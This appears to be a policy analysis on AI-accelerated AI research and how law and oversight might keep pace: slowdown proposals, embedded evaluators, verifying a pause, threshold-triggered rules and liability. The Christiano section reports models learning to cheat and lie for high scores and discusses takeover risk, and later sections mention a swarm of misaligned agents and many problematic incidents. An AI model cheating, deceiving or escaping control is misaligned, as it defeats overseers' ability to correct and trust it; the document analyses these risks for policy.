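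The estimate is at least as uncertain as r, and it assumes that nothing else gets in the way. Chan and colleagues name several possible obstacles, including diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, and work that takes a long time however many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would limit companies to about four generations a year unless they found ways to keep improving one model. Chan and colleagues also say that AI had not yet made research productive enough to set off an explosion, though they think recent models are getting close.

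Chan and colleagues' argument about oversight holds even if the acceleration is much milder. People who stop doing AI research lose the chance to notice faults and, over time, the skill to fix them. Defences also depend on the physical world more than many threats do. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. So Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures and activate them when the evidence arrives. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53, and in May 2030 if it moved as fast as the EU AI Act.

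### Christiano's lectures and the doubters

Paul Christiano went further in three public lectures in November 2026, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's AI institute from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

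He argues that because developers reward models for high scores, models learn to pursue high scores, including by cheating and lying. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face incident unfolded in nearly the same way as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. He recommends slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to slow down more sharply.

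Christiano says that no model or comparable past event supports any particular number, and that every estimate, including his, is subjective. The behaviour he describes is well documented, but there is much less evidence that agents that cheat on a test would go on to defeat a government, because that also depends on how capable models become and how well people defend themselves.

Others think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small community whose premises remain hotly contested, and reports that even within it most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that institutions take decades to absorb a powerful technology, which leaves time to adapt. That argument is strong for jobs and schools,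 where people decide how quickly to adopt AI, but weaker for AI used inside AI companies, which adopt it at once, and for agents that break into other people's systems.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. More data may not settle the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same figures in opposite ways.

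### The call to slow down

Calls for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies since the summer. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). A few days later, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei worried that the "slow and rickety policy apparatus" was at least a year behind the technology. In July, more than 1,000 employees at several companies signed a request for the US government to support international tools for pacing AI, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

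On 12 September Amodei called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
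2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The second step needs government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

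A slowdown of that size would help lawmakers only somewhat. If companies halved the current pace, time horizons would double about every seven months, as they did before 2025. They would then double about six times, instead of eleven, in the 40 months the EU AI Act took. An extra year is long enough to pass a law as quickly as California did, but far too short for one that takes as long as the EU's.

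Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call within two days. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* adds that Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that would test leading models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and later told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Chinese critics dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook" for preserving American dominance.

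Some critics question who would control the pace of AI development, or whether anyone could. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down can also protect their lead. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, said in Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026) that people who think they can control the speed are "just deluding themselves".

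Others think Amodei's plan undermines itself. He wants the United States to slow down while controls on chip exports keep China behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* tests this plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on how much each side values winning and fears losing control, both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes the last case. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting if it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. Sharing evidence of incidents with China might therefore do more to bring about a joint slowdown than chip controls, though the controls could still give the United States more time if China kept racing.

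### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step has gone furthest, because a company can take it alone. Anthropic offered evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). It has since agreed to admit six METR staff on such terms, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could greatly shorten delays like the 113 days between the date of Anthropic's August assessment and METR's review, because they would see problems as they arose instead of waiting for a report.

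Government examiners already work inside the largest American banks, and nuclear plants have resident inspectors. These officials have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR's access depends on company policy. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's autumn report did not ease their doubts. A law that gave evaluators a right of access and a duty to publish would answer most of this objection.

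Embedded evaluators also have unusually broad support. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and recently joined OpenAI, supports them, along with audits and public reports of serious incidents. He disagrees with advocates of a slowdown about rules against self-improvement itself. He argues that using AI to improve AI is an old and useful practice, much as railways carried the materials for more railways, and that the case is different only if AI takes over the development of its successors. A broad ban could also stop work on medicines and on safety, since companies already rely on AI to monitor other AI. But he would outlaw handing control of an AI company to AI.

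The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that AI companies are planning for less human oversight as their models improve, which bears on where that line falls. Anthropic's figures fit her argument. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. People can delegate a quarter of the work and still decide what the company builds. But if the share keeps rising, Ball's rule will need a definition of control that an inspector can check, and nobody has written one yet.

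### Verifying a pause

A pause in AI development lasts only if each rival can see that the others are keeping to it. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

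Limits on training compute would be easier to check than a pause on self-improvement, which would have to cover how companies use their chips for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Outsiders can see little of that use. But much of the progress would continue under compute limits. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, capability would still advance at about 53 per cent of its recent pace.

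Inspectors inside a company could see much more, so a verifiable slowdown among American companies is feasible if the law requires access. A verifiable slowdown between the United States and China is much harder, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

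Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and measures to pace the leading companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this approach inadequate because Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to raise standards. But he reports that Amodei intends the five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state ones. Such an override could affect how quickly laws respond, because the states have so far acted faster than Congress.

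### Rules that start when progress speeds up

Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what should happen if it passes a certain speed. They could pass a law in advance whose stricter duties begin only when a measurement crosses a threshold, as with Anthropic's own rule for dramatic acceleration. This would partly address Collingridge's dilemma, because the law would impose little burden if the acceleration never comes.

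The weak point is measuring the speed-up, which is imprecise and slow. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the legal threshold were a doubling, the central estimate would fall just below it and much of the range above it, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the company had crossed it. METR also needed about a year of results from successive models and 11 weeks at the company. If progress became ten times as fast, those 11 weeks would contain about two years of progress at today's pace.

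A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms, and a false alarm that halted research would cause the harm Ball fears. Legislators could avoid this by making the early duties mild. A measured speed-up of 1.5 times could oblige a company to report more figures and admit more inspectors, while limits on research would need stronger evidence. Legislators could also put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data, by treating a threshold as crossed until the company shows otherwise. The AI companies placed much the same burden on themselves over biological weapons.

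### Whether the law has to follow each model

Most areas of law do not need a new rule for every new product, though some of the worry about pace assumes that AI will need one for every new model. Drivers have owed other people reasonable care for more than a century, and courts have applied that duty to every new kind of car. A legislature could require AI developers to take reasonable precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. The standard of care would then rise with the technology without any amendment, and 40 months of drafting would matter much less.

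Liability works well for ordinary harms, such as those from a faulty medical chatbot, where victims can identify the cause and the company can afford to compensate them. It works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent five times as much expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Small fines do not fix it, and SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation.

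Liability also comes after the harm, and a victim has to prove what happened. Duties that apply before release can still come too late, because companies use their best models internally first. A model could speed up the development of its successor for months before any of the usual duties applied to it. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify which figures companies must report.

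Enforcing a general duty still requires people who know what current models can do and can tell whether a precaution is adequate. Bank examiners, for example, have to understand new financial products even though the law does not name each one. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had behaved in ways an outside evaluator would consider problematic. If a regulator spent one hour reading about each of 20,000 incidents, it would need ten people working full-time for a year.
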